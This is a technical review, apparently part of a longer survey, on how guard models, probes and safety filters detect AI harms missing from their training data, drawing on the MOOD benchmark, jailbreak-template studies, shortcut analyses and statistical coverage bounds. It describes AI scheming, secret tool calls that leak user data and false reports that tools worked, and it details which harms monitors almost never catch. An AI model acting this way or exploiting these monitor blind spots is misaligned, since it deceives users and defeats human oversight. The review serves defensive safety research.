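Translating a request does not change the kind of harm it asks for. Detectors also encounter kinds of harm missing from their labelled examples, and familiar requests that attackers disguise in new ways. Commercial guard models are hard to test on either, because their developers have already trained them on most known failures. A tester would first have to find several new kinds of failure, and developers would probably add these to the training data for their next models.

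### A benchmark with deliberately narrow training data

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models and leaving some known failures out of the training data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The user messages come from HH-RLHF. One language model wrote answers with a chosen degree of harmful intent, and another rated how harmful each answer was.

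Seven test sets contain other kinds of failure. The table shows the share of each set that a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of safe conversations like those in its training data.

| Test set | What happens | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | The assistant gives unsafe answers like those in training | 90.8% |
| Controlling behaviour | The assistant pushes the user towards actions that hurt them | 82.7% |
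| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | The user disguises a harmful request and the assistant answers it | 46.3% |
| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning describes a hidden malicious goal | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool use | The assistant secretly calls a tool, for instance to email the user's data to somebody | 2.8% |
| Deception about missing tools | The assistant pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked | 0.6% |
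| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with security holes | 0.0% |

This guard's average for the seven unfamiliar kinds of harm is 31.3%. The published average of 38.8% is higher because it includes the familiar kind.

The two lowest results, on insecure code and deception about missing tools, are worse than chance, because a guard that flagged conversations at random would catch 1% of any test set. The guard therefore rated these harms as safer than ordinary safe conversations. Lowering the threshold slightly would not catch many of them, because their scores are not close to it.

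Larger models did better on only some kinds of failure. Average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds rose from 21% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 33% for the 27-billion one, and from 21% to 28% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. But none of the six models caught more than 3.1% of hidden tool use or 0.9% of deception about missing tools, and none caught a measurable share of insecure code. Adding a detector for unfamiliar text raised the average by a few points, but recall on these three stayed below 10%.

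Feng and colleagues checked whether the failures were absent from training by having a language model look for each one in samples of the training data. It found matches for controlling behaviour in 7.8% of the guard's training conversations, and for each of the others in less than 3%. They attributed most matches to the checking model's errors. But controlling behaviour had the most matches and by far the highest recall, so it may have been more familiar than the rest.

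The labels also define what counts as unsafe. MOOD's training labels concern harmful answers in chat, so a guard doesn't learn from them that careless code or a false report about a tool is unsafe too. Chat guards may have missed prompt injections for the same reason. The results show that labels for one kind of harm can reveal little about another. They don't estimate what a commercial guard would miss, since its developers have labelled many more kinds of failure.

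### Does more varied training data help?

A guard trained on many kinds of failure might learn what they have in common and recognise a new kind. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of the test sets into the training data. For each of seven kinds of failure, they trained an "all-but-one" guard on the original data plus the other six, then tested it on the one left out.

The all-but-one guard could do better simply because one of its six training failures resembles the missing one. For example, adding only hidden tool use to the training data raised recall on deception about missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. The researchers therefore also trained guards with just one extra failure each. The "union" score is the share of the missing failure's test set caught by at least one of the six guards trained on the other failures. If the all-but-one guard beats the union, training on the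 six failures together has helped beyond their individual similarities to the missing one.

| Test set | Original guard | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
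| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Learning from all the other failures together clearly helped the all-but-one guard detect scheming and hidden tool use. It did worse than the union on jailbreaks, and there was little difference elsewhere. Scheming was the only failure where detection improved on all six models. On the largest Qwen model, for example, the guard caught 0.5% of hidden tool use, while the union caught 3.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

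The comparison somewhat favours the union, though. Each of its six guards wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one guard flags 1%. Varied training might look better if the false-alarm rates were equal.

The all-but-one guards did better than the original guard on all seven failures, and average recall rose from 31% to 52%. Labelling more kinds of failure therefore helps a guard detect unlabelled kinds too, but the benefit is hard to predict. After training on the six other kinds, the guard still missed 98% of the insecure code.

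### Familiar requests inside jailbreak templates

A jailbreak can hide a familiar request inside role play, a fictional setting or irrelevant instructions. BarrierSteer's uneven results against the adaptive attack and the Gemini probes' misses on rewritten attacks suggest that a detector that works well on plain requests can miss disguised ones. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) measured this effect by testing probes on the same harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates.

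The probes were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, and they use the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The table also gives results for a second detector, described below, that uses the hidden states of every token in the user's message.

| Model | Plain requests caught, last token | Jailbreaks caught, last token | Jailbreaks caught, all tokens | XSTest false alarms, last token | XSTest false alarms, all tokens |
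|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The last-token probes missed between 13% and 36% of the disguised requests. They caught more of the plain requests from other datasets: at least 96% of those in HarmBench and 99% of those in AdvBench, another collection of harmful instructions. Lowering the threshold would have caught more jailbreaks, but the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

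Larger probes didn't consistently help either. Each probe first reduces the hidden state to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised recall on jailbreaks from 72% to 78% for Llama, barely changed it for Mistral and lowered it from 64% to 56% for OLMo3.

Doda then measured how much of the relevant difference between prompts remains after the reduction to 64 numbers. The direction from harmless to plain harmful training prompts keeps 9% to 13% of its squared length, while the direction from harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks keeps 2.4% to 3.5%. A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would keep 64/4,096, or 1.6%, on average. The missed-jailbreak figure is low partly because Doda computed that direction from jailbreaks the probe had already missed.

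### What earlier tokens reveal

The probes may have failed because the disguise removes evidence of harm from the last token but leaves it at earlier ones. Doda found the original request inside 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. In each of these, the probe gave a high score somewhere in the request. For Llama, these high scores averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

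This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the highest token score in XSTest's harmless prompts also averaged 0.998 for Llama. When Doda flagged a prompt if any token had a high score, the probes caught every jailbreak but also raised a false alarm on every XSTest prompt. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may mean little.

The detector in the table's "all tokens" columns uses the whole sequence instead. It compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model assigns a probability to a sequence by assuming that it switches between a few unobserved states, here two. The score for a prompt with compressed states *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*T*</sub> is

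(1/*T*) [log *p*<sub>harm</sub>(*z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*T*</sub>) − log *p*<sub>benign</sub>(*z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*T*</sub>)].

The detector's score is positive if the sequence looks more like the harmful prompts. Doda set the threshold on plain training prompts, without any jailbreaks. The detector caught 90% to 94% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, and raised fewer false alarms on XSTest.

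Every templated prompt in the test contained a harmful request, so the detector might be reacting to the templates, which make prompts long and unusual, rather than to the requests inside them. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would show which it reacts to. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and leaves attacks aimed at it to future work.

Some disguises hide a request's meaning from the model as well as from the probe. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) encoded requests with five ciphers. Their probe's AUROC fell to about 0.6, but Llama couldn't read the ciphers, so it could hardly have answered the requests. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama to read them, the probe reached an AUROC of up to 0.989 without retraining, compared with 0.999 on plain text. A probe can therefore still work on a new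 disguise if the model's hidden states represent the request's meaning.

### Do probes learn harm or the form of a prompt?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly learn how harmful prompts are phrased. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using at most 500 prompts from each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But probes trained on harmless instructions from Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets caught between 0% and 31% of HarmBench's requests, depending on the model and the training data.

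Doda's probes caught nearly all plain HarmBench requests, so probes don't have to fail this badly. The choice of datasets may explain much of the difference. The two harmful datasets consist mainly of questions, while most prompts in Alpaca and HarmBench are instructions. A probe could separate its training data fairly well by treating questions as harmful, but it would then miss harmful instructions. The probes that failed can't have relied on this rule alone, because they flagged only 5% to 21% of Dolly's harmless prompts, many of which are questions.

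Wang and colleagues ran three studies to find out what the probes had learned. In one, they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only compares how often words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless prompts. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%, so a detector can do well on these datasets without representing meaning. The probes may have learned something else, though, and the comparison covered only familiar datasets, where almost any method does well.

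In the second, more direct study, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, for instance changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts. Some of the rewrites may have been strange, since the instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes". Even so, error rates this high suggest that the probes relied heavily on form. Their training data contained no harmless prompts written to match the harmful ones, so training did not discourage this.

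In the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their form too. The probes then classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues say this confirms that form had caused the false alarms, but a probe that treats anything unfamiliar as harmless would give the same result. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would test coverage better, because a probe that relied on form should start to miss them. The same study found that certain words also mattered, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

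The language models did much better than the probes when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three of them answered correctly for at least 96.5% of prompts in each of four datasets, including HarmBench. The models could evidently tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes had learned an easier distinction. Training the probes on pairs with the same form but different meanings, as StepGuard did with agents' actions, would make that distinction useless.

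### Shortcuts in larger training sets

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't connected to harm. Fomin found many shortcuts in probes trained on 18 datasets, even though mixing many datasets should make shortcuts less useful. AUROC dropped by 8 to 16.5 percentage points on held-out datasets across four language models. The gap was still 12.5 points among datasets with a substantial mix of malicious and harmless prompts.

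To identify shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. A probe gives feature *j* a weight *w*<sub>*j*</sub>. Let *w*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>(−*i*)</sup> be its weight when dataset *i* is left out of training. The feature's retention is

*r*<sub>*j*</sub> = min<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>(−*i*)</sup> / *w*<sub>*j*</sub>.

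If a feature's weight is 0.8 when the probe is trained on all the datasets but 0.1 when a collection of office emails is left out, its retention is at most 0.125 (0.1/0.8), and the probe has probably been using the feature to recognise those emails. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. This may be an overestimate, because a feature that correctly detects a kind of attack found in only one dataset would also have low retention.

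Fomin tried several standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight and removing from the hidden states the directions that identify datasets, but none closed the gap. The directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that distinguish malicious from harmless prompts, so removing the dataset directions can also remove useful information.

Shortcuts can also come from how a probe combines its token scores. According to He and colleagues, earlier probes for chemical and biological weapons raised false alarms on harmless discussions that used technical terms, even though their training data included plenty of harmless biology. Those probes gave most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so a few alarming words could decide the result.

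He and colleagues instead average token scores over windows of 16 tokens and train the probe on the mean of the eight highest windows. If one window scores 8 because of a technical term and all the others score −1, the maximum is 8, but the mean of the top eight is (8 − 7)/8, or about 0.1. A harmful exchange whose eight highest windows each score 3 would still score 3. He and colleagues also penalise uneven scores in harmless training examples.

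These changes increased recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about 36% compared with strong earlier probes. They helped less on general high-stakes conversations, and long professional discussions full of technical terms still caused false alarms. Requiring more evidence could make the probe easier to evade, since an attacker might spread a request through harmless text. He and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who knew about it.

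### Reading several layers

Wang and colleagues tried the first, middle and last layers separately, and none worked well on unfamiliar data. Combining layers can help more. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested this on nine language models and seven safety benchmarks. They scored the last prompt token at every layer and gave a second classifier summaries of those scores, such as the lowest score and the share of layers on the unsafe side.

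Combining several layers raised average AUROC on familiar benchmarks from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.955. The improvement was larger when a whole benchmark was held out of training, from 0.842 to 0.898. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts that the probes had not trained on, AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.990. A simpler combination of layer scores did nearly as well on average, so most of the benefit comes from using several layers rather than from the particular summaries.

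Sim and Park also compared two ways to score a layer. One trains a linear probe, and the other only checks whether a state is closer to the average safe or the average unsafe training state. They measured how well each method separated the two classes by dividing the gap between the classes' average scores by the spread within each class. For the three hardest held-out benchmarks, this separation fell from 2.80 in training to 0.85 for linear probes, but only from 1.05 to 0.96 for the distance method.

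The optimised boundary separated the training data much better, but most of that advantage disappeared on new data. This is consistent with the trained boundary relying on details peculiar to the training benchmarks, many of which averages ignore. The simpler method is also unreliable. On the three hardest benchmarks, it caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 29% for the full method.

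### Jailbreaks split by date

Testing a detector on a held-out dataset or attack method only approximates testing it on future attacks, because the training data may include attacks newer than those in the test. A more direct test is to train the detector on jailbreaks from before a certain date and evaluate it on later ones. Such tests are rare, partly because most jailbreak collections don't record dates.

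In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks use templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and rated them. The researchers recovered past ratings from an internet archive and sampled ten jailbreaks for each day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes. They added a different harmful request to each template. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

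Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to classify prompts, using only the first month of data. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The later months include old templates that were still popular, so the miss rate for new templates alone could be higher. Performance fell gradually enough that retraining could correct for it without new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled that week's prompts and was then retrained on those labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its average recall was 99.7%, compared with 95.8% for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining on correct labels every week also gave 99.7%.

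This method depends on a good initial detector. When the initial training data covered only one week, retraining on the detector's own labels gave a recall of 97.3% at a 0.3% false-positive rate, compared with 99.8% for retraining on correct labels. If the detector labels a new attack "harmless", it will be retrained on that wrong label.

The dated collection contains human-written jailbreaks but none made by GCG or AutoDAN, which search for effective prompts automatically. The weekly retrained detector caught only 12% of new GCG prompts and 9% of AutoDAN prompts. Its success over ten months had depended on each month's jailbreaks resembling earlier ones.

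Piet and colleagues caught more of these attacks by testing a prompt's effect on a model. If an answer appears harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. The system then inserts ten other harmful requests into the same jailbreak and sends them to a model that normally refuses such requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt. This method caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that had produced harmful answers, compared with 14% and 10% for the retrained detector.

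The method can recognise a new jailbreak style without any labelled examples of it, but it relies on an existing classifier to flag the first harmful answer. If that classifier doesn't recognise the harm, the system never tests the prompt.

The dated test also has limits. JailbreakChat supplied only 76 distinct templates, the attackers were not trying to evade this detector, and the jailbreaks are from 2023, before agents were common. The detector took text as input, not hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly probes become outdated.

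## Can the uncovered part be measured or made smaller?

Every test so far used harms and attacks that somebody had already found. A developer also needs to know how much a detector would miss among undiscovered ones. Statistics can bound this amount only under assumptions about where new cases come from. Several methods can reduce it, but most also cause more false alarms.

### What a clean test can bound

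Suppose a detector catches all of 80 independent unsafe cases. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>80</sup>. This equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/80</sup>, or about 3.7%, which is the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate. If the detector catches all of *n* such cases, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

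Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 held-out harmful behaviours, and no familiar attack succeeded on Gemma. They used nine attack methods and five runs, but attacks on the same behaviour are not independent, so the sample size for a claim about new behaviours is still about 80. The result is therefore compatible with some attack succeeding on up to 3.7% of similar behaviours.

The 3.7% limit applies only to the tested distribution. If 10% of the unsafe cases in use belong to a kind of harm missing from the test, the detector might miss all of them. Its overall miss rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 3.7% + 10%, or about 13%. More test cases of the known kinds would reduce the 3.7% but not the 10%.

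Sampling from actual use would avoid this problem, but harm is rare. If a detector finds nine harmful conversations per million, a developer has to show that it misses at most one per million to show that its coverage is at least 90%. To do that, the developer would have to check about three million unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones.

A detector can also meet a limit on its average miss rate while often missing a particular hazard. Mootz and colleagues set thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses the scores of held-out unsafe cases. They took 598 hazardous actions from a simulation of a ball in a maze, sorted them by score and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. If new hazards come from the same distribution, the filter accepts at most 2% of them on average.

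One of the filters used a latent that did not contain the position of a movable block. It accepted 1.8% of all hazards, in line with the guarantee, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. It also refused 30% of safe actions. A filter with a separately trained encoder accepted 2.9% of the block hazards and refused 16% of safe actions.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next observation will be of a type not seen before. It is *N*<sub>1</sub>/*N*, where *N* is the number of observations and *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

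For example, suppose a developer sorts 500 incidents into types, and 12 of the incidents are the only one of their type. The estimate is 12/500, so about 2.4% of future incidents should be of unseen types. The reasoning is that an incident picked at random from the 500 has a 2.4% chance of being one of those 12, whose types don't appear among the other 499.

The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts incidents into types. Splitting "malware" into twenty kinds would probably create more types with a single incident and raise the estimate. The log also contains only incidents that somebody noticed, so unnoticed harms cannot affect the estimate.

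The estimate mainly assumes that incidents are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, which is false when attackers adapt. Once developers block the known types, attackers have a reason to try others. Most successful attacks could then be of new types, even if the estimate was 2.4% before the change. For example, developers with only a log of the human-written jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected would have had no warning of automatically generated GCG prompts.

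### When the distribution changes

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derived a bound on a classifier's error after a distribution shift. Let *S* be the distribution for which the developer has labels, *T* the new one, and *e*<sub>S</sub>(*f*) and *e*<sub>T</sub>(*f*) the error rates of a detector *f* on each. Then, leaving out a correction for finite samples,

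*e*<sub>T</sub>(*f*) ≤ *e*<sub>S</sub>(*f*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + *λ*.

The developer can estimate *e*<sub>S</sub>(*f*) from the old labelled data. The divergence *d* measures how differently pairs of detectors behave on the two distributions:

*d*(*S*, *T*) = 2 sup<sub>*f*, *f*′</sub> |P<sub>S</sub>(*f* ≠ *f*′) − P<sub>T</sub>(*f* ≠ *f*′)|,

where both detectors have the same design, such as linear probes on one layer. If two of them disagree on 1% of old cases and 30% of new ones, ½*d* is at least 0.29. Estimating *d* requires inputs from the new distribution but no labels, because it only compares detectors with each other.

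The last term, *λ*, is the lowest combined error, *e*<sub>S</sub>(*f*\*) + *e*<sub>T</sub>(*f*\*), that a single detector *f*\* of this design can achieve. It is large if the same hidden state needs different labels in the two settings, for example when one company permits a tool call that another forbids. Estimating *λ* requires labels from the new distribution.

The proof takes three steps. First, the error of *f* on *T* is at most the error of *f*\* on *T* plus the rate at which the two detectors disagree on *T*. Second, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on *S* by at most ½*d*. Third, their disagreement rate on *S* is at most the sum of their errors on *S*. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

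Without new labels, a developer can use the bound only by assuming *λ* is small, and the old data cannot support this assumption. The bound can also be too loose to help. If a linear classifier can tell old from new inputs 95% of the time in an equal mixture, ½*d* is at least 0.9 for linear probes. Yet Fomin's probes worked fairly well on held-out datasets, even though hidden states nearly always revealed a prompt's source.

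Overall error is a poor measure of coverage because if 1% of conversations are unsafe, a detector that flags nothing has an error of only 1%. The developer can apply the bound to unsafe cases alone, so that the error is the miss rate. Then *λ* is zero, since a detector that flags everything makes no mistakes on these cases. But estimating *d* now requires unsafe examples from the new distribution, which somebody has to find and label. These examples are also useful for training, as deployment traces were for Reflection AI's cyber probe.

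### Certified bounds for one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer for one model, one prompt and fixed sampling settings.

The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which the model supplies. The search counts every continuation of a harmful partial answer as harmful too, so it can add the partial answer's probability to a running total and stop exploring that branch. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because the search may leave out harmful answers but never counts one twice.

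To find harmful answers quickly, the search follows a hidden-state direction computed from 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. If this direction is wrong, the search finds fewer harmful answers, so the lower bound is weaker but still valid.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank. Their search generated 1,000 tokens and proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 10%, the limit expected from about 35 harmless samples. That upper limit is about 75,000 times the lower bound. Their sampling formula splits the permitted 5% error between the two ends of the interval, so 80 harmless samples would give an upper limit of 4.5%, compared with 3.7% for a one-sided limit.

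A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe, but a claim that harm is rare needs an upper limit, which here comes from sampling. The method also assumes an oracle that decides whether text is harmful. In several experiments, the oracle only searched for three listed words or phrases. For a prompt about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, an answer counted as harmful if it named Scapy, a general-purpose networking package. If an oracle misses some harm but never flags harmless text, the lower bound is still valid, though the upper limit may be too low.

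### Holding out whole kinds of harm

A developer can estimate how well a detector transfers to a new kind of harm by leaving each known kind out of training in turn and testing the detector on it. The same procedure works for languages and data sources. It requires one training run per held-out group, which takes little compute for probes. Checkervarty's transfer AUROC is a related diagnostic.

The sample size for such an estimate is the number of kinds of failure, not the number of conversations. When Feng and colleagues held out each of seven kinds in turn, recall ranged from 1.9% to 88.5%, so the average of 52% is a poor prediction of recall on an eighth. If the eighth kind were equally likely to rank anywhere among the others, it would have a one-in-eight chance of being harder to detect than all seven. Lowering that chance to 5% would take 19 known kinds. A new kind of harm may also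 differ more from the known kinds than they differ from each other, because people tend to find and label the obvious harms first.

### Flagging unfamiliar conversations

A novelty detector flags inputs unlike its training data, whether or not they seem harmful. Feng and colleagues added two such detectors to the guard models in their MOOD benchmark.

The first uses the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's hidden state *h* and the hidden states of safe training conversations:

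*D*(*h*) = √[(*h* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*h* − *μ*)].

Here *μ* is the average safe state, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The distance therefore measures deviations relative to the usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A state 5 above average in only the first entry has a distance of 5, while a state 5 above average in only the second has a distance of 0.5.

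The second detector uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*T*</sub>:

exp[−(1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)].

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Feng and colleagues trained the model on safe conversations, so unusual conversations should have a higher perplexity.

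They added a multiple of the novelty score to the guard's score, choosing the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar harm. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B, with each threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The Swahili conversations are machine translations of harmless ones.

| Detector | Average recall | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
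| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both novelty detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

For the seven unfamiliar kinds of harm, adding both novelty detectors raised recall from 31% to 39%. Recall rose most for jailbreaks, from 46% to 70%, followed by scheming, from 37% to 51%. It remained below 3% for hidden tool use, deception about missing tools and insecure code.

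Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so a short false claim that a tool worked has little effect on it. Probes that average over tokens missed attacks in long, otherwise harmless inputs for the same reason. The Mahalanobis detector measures distance between the guard's own hidden states, which Feng and colleagues suggest can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. The detector cannot measure a difference that those states don't contain.

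The gain also depended on the model. With both novelty detectors, the smallest Qwen guard reached an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard about 20 times larger that used neither. But on the largest Gemma model, the detectors raised recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%.

Feng and colleagues present the result with 20 Swahili examples as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms, but the benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations. After the harmless examples make Swahili familiar, the novelty detector no longer gives much protection against harmful Swahili, and the guard has to recognise the harm by itself. The guard's 0% false-alarm rate doesn't show that it can, because a guard that never flagged Swahili would have the same rate.

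### Treating only familiar states as safe

Like Robey and colleagues' method, some other robotic safety filters treat states unlike known safe data as unsafe. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a barrier using only safe demonstrations. To create contrasting examples, they train a model of which actions the demonstrator takes in each state. They then sample random actions, keep those that are improbable under this model, and predict the state each would lead to. Training pushes the barrier to be positive at the demonstrated states and negative at the predicted ones.

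In a simulated navigation task, this filter reduced the share of time a robot spent in collisions or outside the room from 46.7% to 0.3%. In a driving task, it reduced the share of time spent in collisions from 81% to 1.6%. Castañeda and colleagues note that training encourages the barrier conditions only at individual points, so it cannot guarantee forward invariance, which means that a system starting in the safe set stays there.

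Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) found in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* that a filter that learns from both safe and unsafe examples can also become more cautious when the data has gaps. When they trained a model of a car's motion on data without right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a crash.

A model trained without examples of a failure can wrongly predict a safe outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model that had never been trained on a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the simulated car drove into that area, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions can accept the dangerous action.

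To prevent this, Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, *u*. They replace the learned safety margin *ℓ*(*z*) with

min{*ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*)}, with *κ* > 0.

This is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold *ε*. The threshold is set by conformal calibration on familiar data, which limits false alarms on that data but not the share of new hazards missed.

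The filter was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The last column shows how often the filter intervened.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliar states only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
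| Known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

Staying close to successful runs did not prevent most failures. Making the filter guard against uncertainty as well as known failures cut the failure rate by a third, but the filter intervened about five times as often and left more tasks unfinished. In a separate test with a simulated car, raising the threshold *ε* by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%.

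A language model that refused everything unfamiliar would probably refuse far too much, as the Swahili conversations in MOOD illustrate. Closeness to safe data is also weaker evidence of safety for text, since a false report that a tool worked can look almost exactly like a true one. Giving unfamiliar conversations a second check therefore makes more sense than refusing them.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

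In two-stage systems like those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the larger model checks only what the first stage passes on. If the first stage passes on a share *q* of some kind of harm and the larger model catches a share *r* of what it receives, the system catches a share *qr* of that harm.

For harms that the first stage confidently scores as safe, *q* is close to zero. Feng and colleagues' guard gave insecure code lower scores than it gave many ordinary safe conversations, so passing on only conversations with intermediate scores would leave most of the insecure code unchecked, however good the larger model was. Also passing on unfamiliar conversations would help with harms that look unusual.

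A developer can also pass on a random sample of the remaining traffic. At a sampling rate of 1%, *q* is at least 1% for every kind of harm. Sampling blocks few harmful conversations, but it can reveal harms that the detector and the novelty score both miss, if the larger model or a human reviewer recognises them.

### Adding barriers as new harms appear

Developers can add a barrier for each new harm, as Tran and colleagues propose, and may need few labels to do so. But the new barrier cannot prevent the incidents that revealed the harm. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how often such incidents will occur if attackers don't adapt.

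False alarms accumulate as developers add barriers. If 14 barriers each wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless conversations, and their errors were independent, together they would flag 6.8%. To keep the total at 1%, each could flag only about 0.07%. Developers would have to make the old barriers less sensitive to stay within that limit, so those barriers would miss some unsafe states they used to catch.
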